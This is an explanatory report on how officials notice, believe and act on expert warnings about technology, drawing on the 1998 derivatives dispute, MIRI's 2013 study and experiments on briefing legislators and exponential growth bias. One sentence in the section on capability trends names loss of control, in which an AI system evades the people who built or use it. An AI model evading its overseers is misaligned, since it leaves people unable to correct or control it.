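# How decision-makers respond to expert warnings about technology: capability trends compared with catastrophic risks

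## Two kinds of warning, and what counts as a response

Governments rely on specialists inside and outside the civil service to tell them when a technology is about to cause trouble. An expert warning is a public or official statement, by people with relevant knowledge, that a specified harm or loss will become likely unless somebody acts. Decision-makers, or officials, are the legislators, ministers, regulators and civil servants with authority to spend public money, make or enforce rules, or direct an agency. Some warnings lead to a law within a couple of years, others go unanswered for decades, and a few provoke officials into doing the opposite of what the experts wanted.

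Political scientists, psychologists and economists have long studied parts of this process. In 2013, researchers worried about artificial intelligence (AI) began studying it too, to learn whether governments would respond in time to a future danger.

### Capability trends and catastrophic risks

Many warnings describe a capability trend, which is a measurable, continuing improvement in what a technology can do or in what it costs. Suppose banks protect payments with a code that takes $100 million worth of computing to break, and the price of computing halves every two years. After twenty years, breaking the code costs about $100,000. A cryptographer can tell officials roughly when thieves will be able to afford the attack, and officials can check that forecast against computing prices as they fall. The attack may cause large financial losses, but it doesn't threaten anyone's survival.

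A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or comparable damage. A virologist who warns that a new pathogen could cause a pandemic and kill millions is warning of a catastrophic risk. There is often no price curve to extend, and the disaster may never happen even if the virologist is right about the odds. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

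Lawmakers have drawn these lines in different places. The U.S. Code limits existential risk to outcomes that would end in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk more broadly, covering events serious enough to harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, such as severe pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. California set a far lower threshold in its 2025 law on advanced AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A threshold of one million deaths would be 20,000 times California's figure of 50. Anyone comparing governments' records on the two kinds of warning therefore has to check how much harm the experts had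 in mind, whatever label they used.

One technology can prompt both kinds of warning. The California legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in one sentence of their findings. Hacking resembles the bank code because attacks become cheaper as the tools improve, and people can measure how fast. A biological attack could kill on the scale of a pandemic. Loss of control means that an AI system evades the people who built or use it, and some experts think this could threaten all of humanity. An official who hears only that "experts are worried about AI" does not know which kind of warning it is.

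### Four steps between a warning and an action

Four things have to happen before a warning changes anything: an official notices it, the official believes it or at least thinks it likely enough to matter, an office or person becomes formally responsible for the danger (its "risk owner"), and money or rules follow. The order can vary, and a warning can stall at any point. The remedy depends on where it stalls. For example, more publicity will not help if everyone has heard the warning but no one is responsible for the danger.

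Responsibility can exist largely on paper. In December 2022 Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code lists the officials they must consult in sixteen numbered entries, which include the national security adviser, the Treasury secretary and the head of NASA. A report was due within a year, and then every ten years. The law assigns responsibility for the assessment, but does not by itself assign responsibility for each of the threats.

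Clear responsibility does not guarantee action either. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had power under a 1994 law to set lending standards for every mortgage lender in the country. It also knew about the abuses. *Deregulation* (Born, 2011) says that lenders, consumer groups and the Federal Reserve's own staff had all reported that standards were slipping. The bank's general counsel later attributed the inaction to a mind-set that the market should police itself unless somebody had already identified a problem. Its leaders had noticed the trend but did not believe that it called for rules.

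### Kinds of response, and how to time them

Officials can respond to a warning in several ways, even if they don't follow its recommendations. They dismiss it when they reject its content or its author's standing. They delay when they put off the decision, usually for further study. They take symbolic action when they do something visible, such as giving a speech or forming a committee, that doesn't reduce the danger. They take substantive action when they commit money or adopt binding rules to reduce the harm.

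Most of these appear in the history of over-the-counter derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset or event and which the parties negotiate directly instead of trading on an exchange. The warning about them resembled a capability-trend warning, although they are financial products and not machines, because the market was quickly outgrowing the rules written for it. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for futures and options, exempted many of these contracts from most of its requirements. Scandals and large losses followed, and in 1994 Congress's audit office reported that the market posed serious risks to the financial system. In May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) in the Federal Register to ask whether the market needed more regulation.

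In less than a day, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator dismissed the warning. Their joint statement (Treasury Office of Public Affairs, 1998) expressed "grave concerns" about the CFTC's paper rather than about derivatives. They questioned whether the agency had jurisdiction and feared that its action would put the legality of existing contracts in doubt. The U.S. Treasury later argued that the paper had created uncertainty in a thriving market. This argument had merit, since doubts about whether contracts are legal can unsettle a market, but it largely failed to address the dangers Born had raised.

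In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an investment fund, came close to defaulting on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion, which it had built up on less than $5 billion of capital. Fourteen of its trading partners rescued it, at the urging of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A few weeks later Congress chose delay and barred the CFTC from regulating the market for six months. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, from the watchdog group POGO, recounts that supporters defended the pause as time for study. In December 2000 Congress removed the CFTC's authority over these contracts altogether. That law doesn't quite fit any of the usual categories. It is probably best described as a dismissal of the warning, because although it was binding and dealt with the same subject, it reduced oversight.

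The market then grew more than sevenfold in seven and a half years, doubling on average at least every two years and eight months. It peaked at $672.6 trillion in face value in June 2008, shortly before the worst of the financial crisis. Substantive action came only in 2010. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Gensler (2010) said on 1 July that the bill then before Congress would bring comprehensive regulation to the market for the first time. The bill became law later that month as the Dodd-Frank Act.

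Two intervals describe a history like this one. Response lag is the time from the first specific public warning to the first funded or binding measure that addresses it. Lead time is the time from a warning to the arrival of the capability or harm it describes. When the lag is longer than the lead time, the measure comes too late to prevent the harm. Both depend on where the clock starts and, for lead time, on which harm stops it:

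| Warning | Lead time to the LTCM rescue, September 1998 | Lead time to the crisis of September 2008 | Response lag to July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office report, 1994 | about 4 years | about 14 years | about 16 years |
| CFTC paper, May 1998 | 4 months | 10 years 4 months | 12 years 2 months |

On any of these counts the response was late. In other cases the verdict can depend on the starting date. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list compiled by a group that studies the future of AI, pairs alarming events with the policies that followed them. One pair is the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible. The treaty came within two years of the discovery, but the lag is longer if measured from scientists' earlier prediction of the damage.

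Timing is a better test of how governments handle capability trends than of how they handle catastrophic risks. An analyst can estimate a trend's lead time in advance and correct the estimate as the trend continues. Nobody knows the lead time of a disaster until it happens, and if it never happens, there is no figure to compare with the lag.

### The 2013 study of policy-makers and AI

The question of how far the record of ordinary cases can stand in for extreme ones came up in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the effects of smarter-than-human machines. In the forum post *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser (2013) set out a hopeful argument, with a structure taken from the researcher Carl Shulman. It held that powerful people will probably take safety measures if visible signals precede advanced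 AI, that such signals are likely because performance in most fields of computing improves smoothly, and that the measures will be enough. Muehlhauser doubted each part. He argued that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, put the chance of no visible signals above 10 per cent, and thought the safety measures would probably fall short.

Muehlhauser then collected existing views in *Elites and AI* (2013), cautioning that the sample was not representative. One of the optimists, Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that only two nuclear weapons had ever been used in war although more than ten thousand existed, and that people with no interest in the far future would still want to avoid a disaster in their own lifetimes. MIRI asked Sinick to look at how policy-makers had handled earlier problems. Because Sinick began as an optimist, the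 gloomier findings that followed are a little more persuasive than they would be from a known pessimist.

MIRI published the results as *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with broadly human abilities). It had promised beforehand to publish the whole email exchange behind the findings. A sister project, *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013), followed the same practice, so readers could see how much work went into each conclusion.

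Muehlhauser and Sinick began with six features of the AI problem that would make a historical case informative if the case shared them:

1. The threat may become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience with it when it does.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. Getting ready for it properly may demand a lot of painstaking work beforehand.
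5. The people making policy have a large personal stake in getting it right.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Climate change seemed an obvious case to study, but MIRI set it aside. The harm would fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers had much less of a personal stake in preventing it. The expected damage also looked small compared with that of AI. Under mid-range forecasts, the world's poorest would lose about 20 per cent of income a year, and the study found little scientific support for outcomes near extinction.

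Geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage satellites and power grids, were excluded solely because their expected losses were too small. Estimates ranged from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the highest estimate adds up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with the roughly $13 trillion that the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans. The comparison is rough because most of the loss could come from one very severe storm, which a yearly average doesn't show.

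Global coordination eradicated smallpox, but the disease was thousands of years old when the campaign began, and rich countries could save money by ending it. The United States alone spent about $100 million on routine vaccination in 1968. Sinick looked only briefly at three other cases. Experts on cyberwarfare disagreed too much for a quick verdict. The response to ozone-depleting chemicals may have been surprisingly swift, though Sinick relied on the first hundred pages of one book. Leaders made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, and Sinick thought that even a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war would make the crisis evidence against them.

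That left the financial crisis as the main example, though it fits none of the six features without some qualification. It came as a surprise, but financial crises recur. Preventing it called for national coordination more than global. Sinick could not tell how much advance work prevention would have taken, and for almost everyone involved the crisis was not a matter of life and death. He nevertheless judged the bad decisions behind it "a small but significant challenge" to the hope that policy-makers will handle AI well. The crisis hurt a great many people, including powerful ones, and they still failed to foresee and prevent it. The apparent reasons were overconfidence, neglect of unlikely disasters, and a habit of assuming that the problem was somebody else's job, all of which could recur with AI.

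The official record supports part of this reading and complicates the rest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded in 2011 that it had been avoidable and that people in charge had "ignored or discounted" the warning signs. But MIRI described senior officials as ignoring Born's warnings, and they did notice them. They did not believe her, answered within hours, and then worked to stop the CFTC. MIRI also suggested that some risks had fallen outside every agency's remit. The commissioners did find gaps in oversight, but they rejected the idea that regulators had lacked power, and wrote that in many areas regulators had plenty and chose not to use it. Born sat on that commission and voted for its report, so neither her account nor the commission's is neutral on the 1998 dispute, although the dates and statutes do not depend on either account.

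MIRI said that its findings were initial, that its investigations were shallow, and that it could not yet draw a confident conclusion about the main question. Sinick's view of the financial crisis rested on a single book, by the former Federal Reserve vice chairman Alan Blinder, and several of the seven causes in that book, such as reckless lending and the failures of the rating agencies, concern private firms more than officials. MIRI listed further cases to examine, including pandemics, near-Earth objects and recombinant DNA. By then, however, it was shifting to other work. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) described turning from strategy research to technical research at the start of that year. Later writers have been similarly cautious in using history. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares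 three past technologies on the grounds that no single one is a perfect analogy for AI.

The study left open whether a poor record on moderate risks predicts a poor record on extreme ones, and MIRI's choices support both answers. It discounted climate change partly because officials had little personally at stake, which implies that they would act differently if their own lives were in danger. But it gave weight to the financial crisis because overconfidence and neglect of unlikely disasters might carry over to AI, which implies that they would act much the same. Sinick's remarks on the bystander effect suggest a way to reconcile the two. People who think a risk is large will deal with it to save themselves, even if it is nobody's job, while people who think it is small will leave it to others. If so, the size of a danger changes what officials do only once they believe the warning, and they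 have little to go on in deciding whether to believe a warning about a danger the world has never experienced.

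## How a warning gets an official's attention

An official has to notice a warning before believing or rejecting it, and most officials have little time. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) describes Kent Roe, who spends up to 40 days a year as one of 70 members of South Dakota's House of Representatives. He is also a farmland appraiser and sits on a utility company's board and a church council. The state's lawmakers have roughly 60 staff to help with research and drafting, fewer than in any other state, and Roe increasingly relies on AI to keep up.

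Members of Congress have more help but also more to cover. The federal budget has 66 categories of spending, not counting the financial ones, and Congress holds hundreds of recorded votes each session. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Christian Fong recalls reading bills to decide how to vote on them and failing to understand about three quarters.

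*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) starts from the idea that attention is scarce in politics, while information is plentiful. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies all have reason to supply information, because a rival will if they don't. An expert with a warning competes with all of them for officials' limited attention, so providing more information would not solve the problem of getting noticed.

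Assistants sort much of what is sent to an official. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist who worked as an unpaid intern in a Southern state legislature, found that most of an office's activity took place in the room where the assistants sat, and that they were the ones who knew what was happening. Staff can also get little guidance. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional aides whose only instruction is that the boss "wants to do something on AI". The Office of Technology Assessment used to help Congress with such requests and produced about 750 reports in 23 years, but Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Company briefings now fill part of the gap.

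Closing an office like that can change what legislators attend to. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) looked at what happened when the Southern legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. The median House member cosponsored (publicly signed on to support) 12.5 per cent of veterans' bills before the closure and 4.7 per cent in the next assembly. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause.

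A slow trend competes poorly for an official's attention because nobody has to deal with it this week. If the cost of breaking a bank's encryption halves every two years, it falls by only about 0.7 per cent a week. An official with a budget vote on Thursday loses almost nothing by putting off the encryption problem until the following week, but another vote then will give the same reason to delay.

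### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Jones and Baumgartner turned this habit into a general theory of policy change, which they call disproportionate information processing. An ideal official would weight many imperfect indicators by relevance and reliability and adjust policy in proportion to their total, but real officials tend to focus on one indicator and neglect the rest. As the neglected conditions change, policy falls further behind what all the indicators together would justify. Eventually something makes the gap impossible to ignore, and officials rush to catch up, often overcorrecting. In Jones and Baumgartner's example, American policy-makers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of abused prisoners came out.

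Suppose an official estimates the danger to payment security as a weighted average of five indicators. This year's fraud losses have a weight of 0.8, and the other four indicators, including the falling price of computing, have a weight of 0.05 each. If the computing indicator worsens by 10 points, the official's estimate of the danger rises by half a point. With equal weights, it would rise by two points.

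The rules and bargaining of government add friction. In the simplest version of the theory, R = βS − C, where R is the change in policy, S is the strength of the signal, β is the benefit officials get from responding to it, and C is the cost of reaching a decision. Policy doesn't change until βS is larger than C. If β is 0.5 and C is 10, a signal of 18 changes nothing and a signal of 30 produces a change of 5. Jones and Baumgartner think fixed costs are unrealistic. The cost may start high and fall as the signal grows, because people who might have blocked a change support it instead. If C has dropped to 2 by the time the signal reaches 30, the change is 13.

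The theory also predicts that if officials responded in proportion to many signals, yearly budget changes would form a bell curve, or normal distribution. The sum of many separate influences of similar weight tends to follow a bell curve even if the individual influences don't. Jones and Baumgartner checked this reasoning with 10,000 random draws for each of five irregular indicators. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails. The kurtosis was 2.94 when the indicators had equal weights and 5.65 when one had a weight of 0.8.

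Yearly changes in government budgets are far from a bell curve. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, examined 3,831 yearly changes in US federal spending categories between 1947 and 2012. The changes scored 0.621 on a scale called L-kurtosis, where a bell curve scores 0.123. Most categories barely moved in most years, medium-sized changes were scarce, and very large rises and cuts were far more common than in a bell curve. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium and have also found it in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

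Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, studied the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction increases at later stages of policy-making, which makes the jumps harder to produce. An expert who has persuaded legislators to discuss a danger may still be far from getting a law or a budget to address it.

The main objections concern what causes the pattern. We can infer from budgets that officials are inattentive only if the problems governments face would themselves produce a bell curve, and *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) shows that this requires the problems' variability to stay constant over time. If events called for changes of about 2 per cent in each of nine calm years, and then a war called for 60 per cent, a government that responded perfectly every year would still leave a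 record of many tiny changes and one enormous one.

Another objection is that some of the jumps have little to do with attention. Epp and Baumgartner cite work by Peter John and Shaun Bevan, who traced about half of the large policy shifts they identified in Britain to either procedural reclassification or decisions that almost no one in the public was following. Epp and Baumgartner tested their own data by removing the categories most likely to mislead, such as spending that follows automatic formulas, and the overall shape hardly changed. That test addresses the objection about misleading categories, but not the one about uneven events. Budget figures also don't show who warned whom, so a sudden rise in spending looks the same whether officials had ignored experts for a decade or the problem had appeared that spring. The theory plausibly explains why warnings go unanswered for so long,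 but the case histories support it more directly than the budget data do.

### A problem, a proposal and an opening

Pressure can force officials to act even when it doesn't make clear what they should do. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington to explain why some ideas become law. Officials recognise problems, specialists work out proposals, and elections or shifts in public mood change what is politically possible. Kingdon argued that these three processes run largely independently. Major change becomes likely when they coincide, in what he called a policy window. The window may close within months, so somebody has to have the proposal ready and be willing to put time and reputation into promoting it.

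The derivatives dispute fits this account fairly well. In 1998 Born could point to a problem, but she had no political opening and no finished proposal, since the CFTC had only asked questions in its paper. By 2010 the financial crisis had made the problem hard to deny, a new administration wanted legislation, and Congress was considering a detailed bill.

Kingdon's model can also show where an issue is stuck. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* applies it to 63 AI policy documents that the US government collected between 2016 and 2020. Officials paid striking attention to ethics, but their proposed solutions were less advanced. There were doubts about whether people would accept them, and the agencies that would have to carry them out faced institutional constraints. More publicity about ethical problems would have done little to remove those obstacles.

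The model makes it easy to identify a policy window after a law has passed, but predicting when the next one will open is much harder. It still gives experts a reason to draft a workable measure before anyone asks for one.

### Experiments on getting through to legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what experts should put in messages to legislators. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar that December. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. Some offices received a story, others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of these three kinds of email had one version that stressed economic and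 technological competition and one that stressed ethical and social effects. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone followed the links to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. They judged the two equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the story.

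Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of party. That result may be out of date, since *How new issues become polarized*, which includes a survey of 129 state legislators, examines whether AI is becoming a partisan issue. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The second finding is a problem for anyone trying to spread a warning, because the legislatures with the least access to information are also harder to reach.

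A click is weak evidence of how a legislator will decide. An assistant may have made it, it doesn't show that the legislator believed anything, and the study did not measure bills or votes. The emails also offered general information about AI policy, and an official who opens a fact sheet might react quite differently to a claim that a particular safeguard will fail in five years.

Other experiments suggest that stories do not always help. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials of emails about substance-use research. Policy-makers clicked more often when the senders wrote about their own experience or motives, but opened and answered the emails less often when the senders told somebody else's story. A difference in comparisons may explain why the Williams story nevertheless succeeded. The substance-use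 emails all included a fact sheet, so the trials measured what a story adds to research, whereas Schiff and Schiff compared a story with an introduction to a think tank, which is easier to beat. Stories can also reduce support among readers who do pay attention, as Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found with state legislators and childcare policy.

Zelizer's experiments measured something closer to action, which was whether legislators publicly supported real bills. In 2015 Zelizer was the intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, and prepared short research reports on 16 pending bills. For each of 76 legislators, he drew four of the bills at random and explained them in a private meeting, with about 15 minutes of discussion. This produced 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without one for comparison. Legislators cosponsored the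 bill in 13.5 per cent of the briefed pairs and 8.1 per cent of the others. The briefings therefore yielded about 16 extra cosponsorships, or roughly one for every 20 times he explained a bill to a legislator.

One of the bills contained a serious drafting error, so its briefing was the closest thing in the experiment to a warning. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but legislators who had heard about it were still 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than those who had not. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, and one bill can't establish a rule, but the result suggests that bad news from a trusted source can still influence legislators after the problem has been fixed.

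For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer repeated the briefings in the same legislature in 2016 and added a citizen advocate, who gave the same information to other legislators. They also ran three trials in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The table gives the share of possible endorsements that legislators made, measured by cosponsorship in the South and tweets in the North. The last column adjusts for differences between bills.

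| Trial | Source of the information | Without it | With it | Adjusted difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2015, in person | Legislative staffer | 8.1% | 13.5% | +5.0 (1.7) |
| South, 2016, in person | Legislative staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| South, 2016, in person | Citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| North, 2016, email | College lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
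| North, 2017, email and post | College lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| North, 2018, email | Trade association president | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The large raw gap for the staffer in 2016 is misleading, because that group had by chance received more of the bills that were popular anyway. Researchers usually don't rule out luck unless an estimate is about twice its standard error, and the adjusted estimate of 4.0 falls short of that. Camp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the staffer had influence and the lobbyists had none. The 2015 result makes this reasonable, but the evidence that the messenger made the difference is weaker than their summary implies. It does seem clear that an opened email may not change what a legislator says in public.

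Information also spreads between legislators, so an expert doesn't have to reach all of them. Zelizer checked whether briefings affected legislators who shared an office with the person he had briefed. He put this indirect effect at nearly 80 per cent of the direct one in his dissertation, and at about 60 per cent in a later interview with the Niskanen Center. Fong found something similar in Congress by following members who joined a committee mid-session. Colleagues who had been cosponsoring the new member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. An expert with a technical warning may therefore do best to brief the two or three members whom others consult on the subject.

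Even a cosponsored bill can fail for ordinary reasons. One of Zelizer's bills would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarship entitlement. Hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it, but it would have cost the state more than $200,000 a year, and it did not pass.

### Does it take an incident?

Many people who work on policy believe that officials act only after something goes wrong. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials. A gradual trend, such as a price that falls a little every month, meets none of these conditions.

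Birkland found that the policy response to a disaster depended on more than its size. An organised community of scientists and engineers could use each new earthquake to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes did great damage, but there was no comparable group for them, and Congress talked mostly about relief. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability for about 14 years. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill broke the deadlock, but legislators also had proposals ready to adopt from those years of debate.

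Without such preparation, spending tends to rise and then fall back. Epp and Baumgartner calculated how closely each year's spending in a category follows the previous year's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Social Security scores 0.99, and space flight scores 0.95 because its spending stayed well above its old level even after the cuts that followed the moon landings. Disaster relief scores 0.20. Congress pays for the emergency and then cuts spending again, which is sensible for relief but does nothing to prevent the next disaster.

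An incident can leave a danger less regulated than before, as the near-default of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did. The fund's trading partners had contained the damage, so opponents of regulation could treat the episode as closed. They also had more power than the people who wanted to use it to argue for regulation.

Officials sometimes act without an incident. In John and Bevan's British figures, many large shifts happened with hardly any public attention. US media coverage of pesticides also turned negative without any single accident causing the change. Until 1957 an average of 93 per cent of articles were favourable, compared with 29 per cent afterwards. Evidence of harm to wildlife and people had been building up, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* brought it together in 1962. The federal government banned most uses of the insecticide DDT ten years later. Tests of whether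 an incident is necessary are also flawed, because incidents are so common that almost any law will have followed one, and researchers who start from famous disasters rarely count the accidents that led to nothing.

A focusing event need not be a disaster, either. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* credits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 with spurring state policy-makers to act. Most people had not followed the steady improvement in language models, but anyone could try the chatbot. In 2026, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI, according to Transformer. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and the count doesn't show how many of the bills addressed a danger that experts had identified.

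Public interest can draw officials' attention to some issues more than others. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public tweets about AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Members' attention tended to follow public discussion when the public was discussing economics, but not when it was discussing ethics. If the same holds for warnings, public discussion should draw more official attention to a warning about jobs or bank losses than to one about fairness.

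Waiting for an incident is a poor strategy for many capability trends. Thieves who have broken a bank's code will want to keep it secret, so the trend may pass the dangerous point without officials seeing anything. With a catastrophic risk, the first clear incident may be the catastrophe itself. Some advocates therefore stage a harmless version in advance. The founders of CivAI, the nonprofit in the Pluribus News report, have demonstrated the dangers of AI to federal standards staff and to a multistate group of lawmakers working on regulation. Unlike a trend line, a demonstration has a date and an audience, but Zelizer's results suggest its effect will depend heavily on whether the audience trusts the presenter.

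## Why officials misjudge fast-growing technologies

An official who has noticed a warning about a capability trend still has to judge how soon the danger will arrive. People are bad at this when the trend is exponential, meaning it grows by a constant percentage each period. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year gains 10 in the first year and about 24 in the tenth. Most people expect the later gains to be closer to the early ones, so they underestimate where the trend will end up. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias.

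### Experiments on exponential growth bias

The best-known experiment dates from 1975 and has serious flaws. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes how William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an air pollution index for five consecutive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked some participants to predict the index five years later, and counted 25,000 as the right answer. In some versions of the test, 90 per cent of participants guessed less than half of that, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth. Drawing the figures as a curve or asking for a prediction for each year in between did not help.

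Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, pointed out that researchers had cited this study for decades without noticing two errors. First, the series isn't exponential. The index grows by a factor of 2.3 in the first year and 2.9 in the second, and if it kept growing at its latest rate, it would reach about 21,000 rather than 25,000. Second, pollution need not grow exponentially, so a participant who expected it to level off was making a different assumption, not an arithmetic mistake. The first error hardly matters when so many guesses were below 2,500, but the second could explain some of the low answers.

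Later experiments are more convincing. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Because those days had already passed, participants didn't have to assume anything about the future. Their combined estimates formed almost a straight line, which was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

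When other researchers asked participants how they had reached their answers, about a third had simply multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff describe the error with a formula that allows for people who are only partly wrong. If a quantity starts at x and grows at rate r for t periods, a person expects it to reach

αx(1 + r)^t + (1 − α)x(1 + rt),

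where α is 1 for someone who makes no mistake and 0 for someone who thinks in straight lines. For a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles six times, the correct answer is 64 and the straight-line answer is 7. A person with an α of 0.5 expects 35.5.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help. Teichman and Zamir cite a study in which raising the reward from $15 to $75 had no effect. Calculators help less than one might expect, because many people don't know what to calculate. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that participants also strongly overestimated their own accuracy, which gives them little reason to ask for help.

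### Why doubling times work better than percentages

How an expert describes a trend can greatly affect how people judge it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested this in late March 2020 with 227 Swiss university students from fields such as law, medicine and architecture. The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. One group was given the daily percentage growth in cases, and the other was given the number of days cases took to double. Both groups then estimated the number of cases after 30 days, without a calculator.

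| Question | Correct answer | Median answer from growth rate | Median answer from doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases with fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by switching from fast to slow growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

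When growth was fast, the typical student who read a percentage guessed too low by a factor of 67, compared with a factor of 4 for the typical student who read a doubling time. The change of wording helped a lot, but 67 per cent of the students who read doubling times still guessed too low. The last question, about how much good a measure would do, is the closest to a policy decision. Both groups did worst on it, and many students made a larger error than their other two answers would have implied. An official may therefore accept that a trend is dangerous and still underrate the value of slowing it down.

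Most of the students knew that people underestimate exponential growth. At least 83 per cent of each group thought that most other participants would guess too low. Telling officials about this bias is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Presenting a trend as a decline also helps. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw a quantity shrinking instead of growing. An expert could therefore say that the cost of breaking a code is halving, rather than that attackers' computing power is doubling. Even so, only about a quarter of the participants who saw shrinking numbers gave statistically correct answers.

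More data can make people worse at predicting exponential growth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports an experiment in which people predicted better from the series 3, 20, 148 than from 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, although both covered the same period. The jumps look more dramatic in the shorter series. An official who receives monthly updates on a technology may find each one unremarkable, while a colleague who sees only the figures from two years ago and today is alarmed.

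People also underestimate exponential growth when they read it from charts. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues (2021) showed epidemic curves to 122 people, who underestimated growth most on ordinary scales, late in an epidemic. They did better with logarithmic scales, on which every doubling takes up the same height and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Feedback may be the most useful aid. In the randomised trial in *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020), breaking a prediction into short steps reduced the bias, but showing people their past errors, or giving them a range from a statistical model, reduced it more.

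### Do officials make the same mistake?

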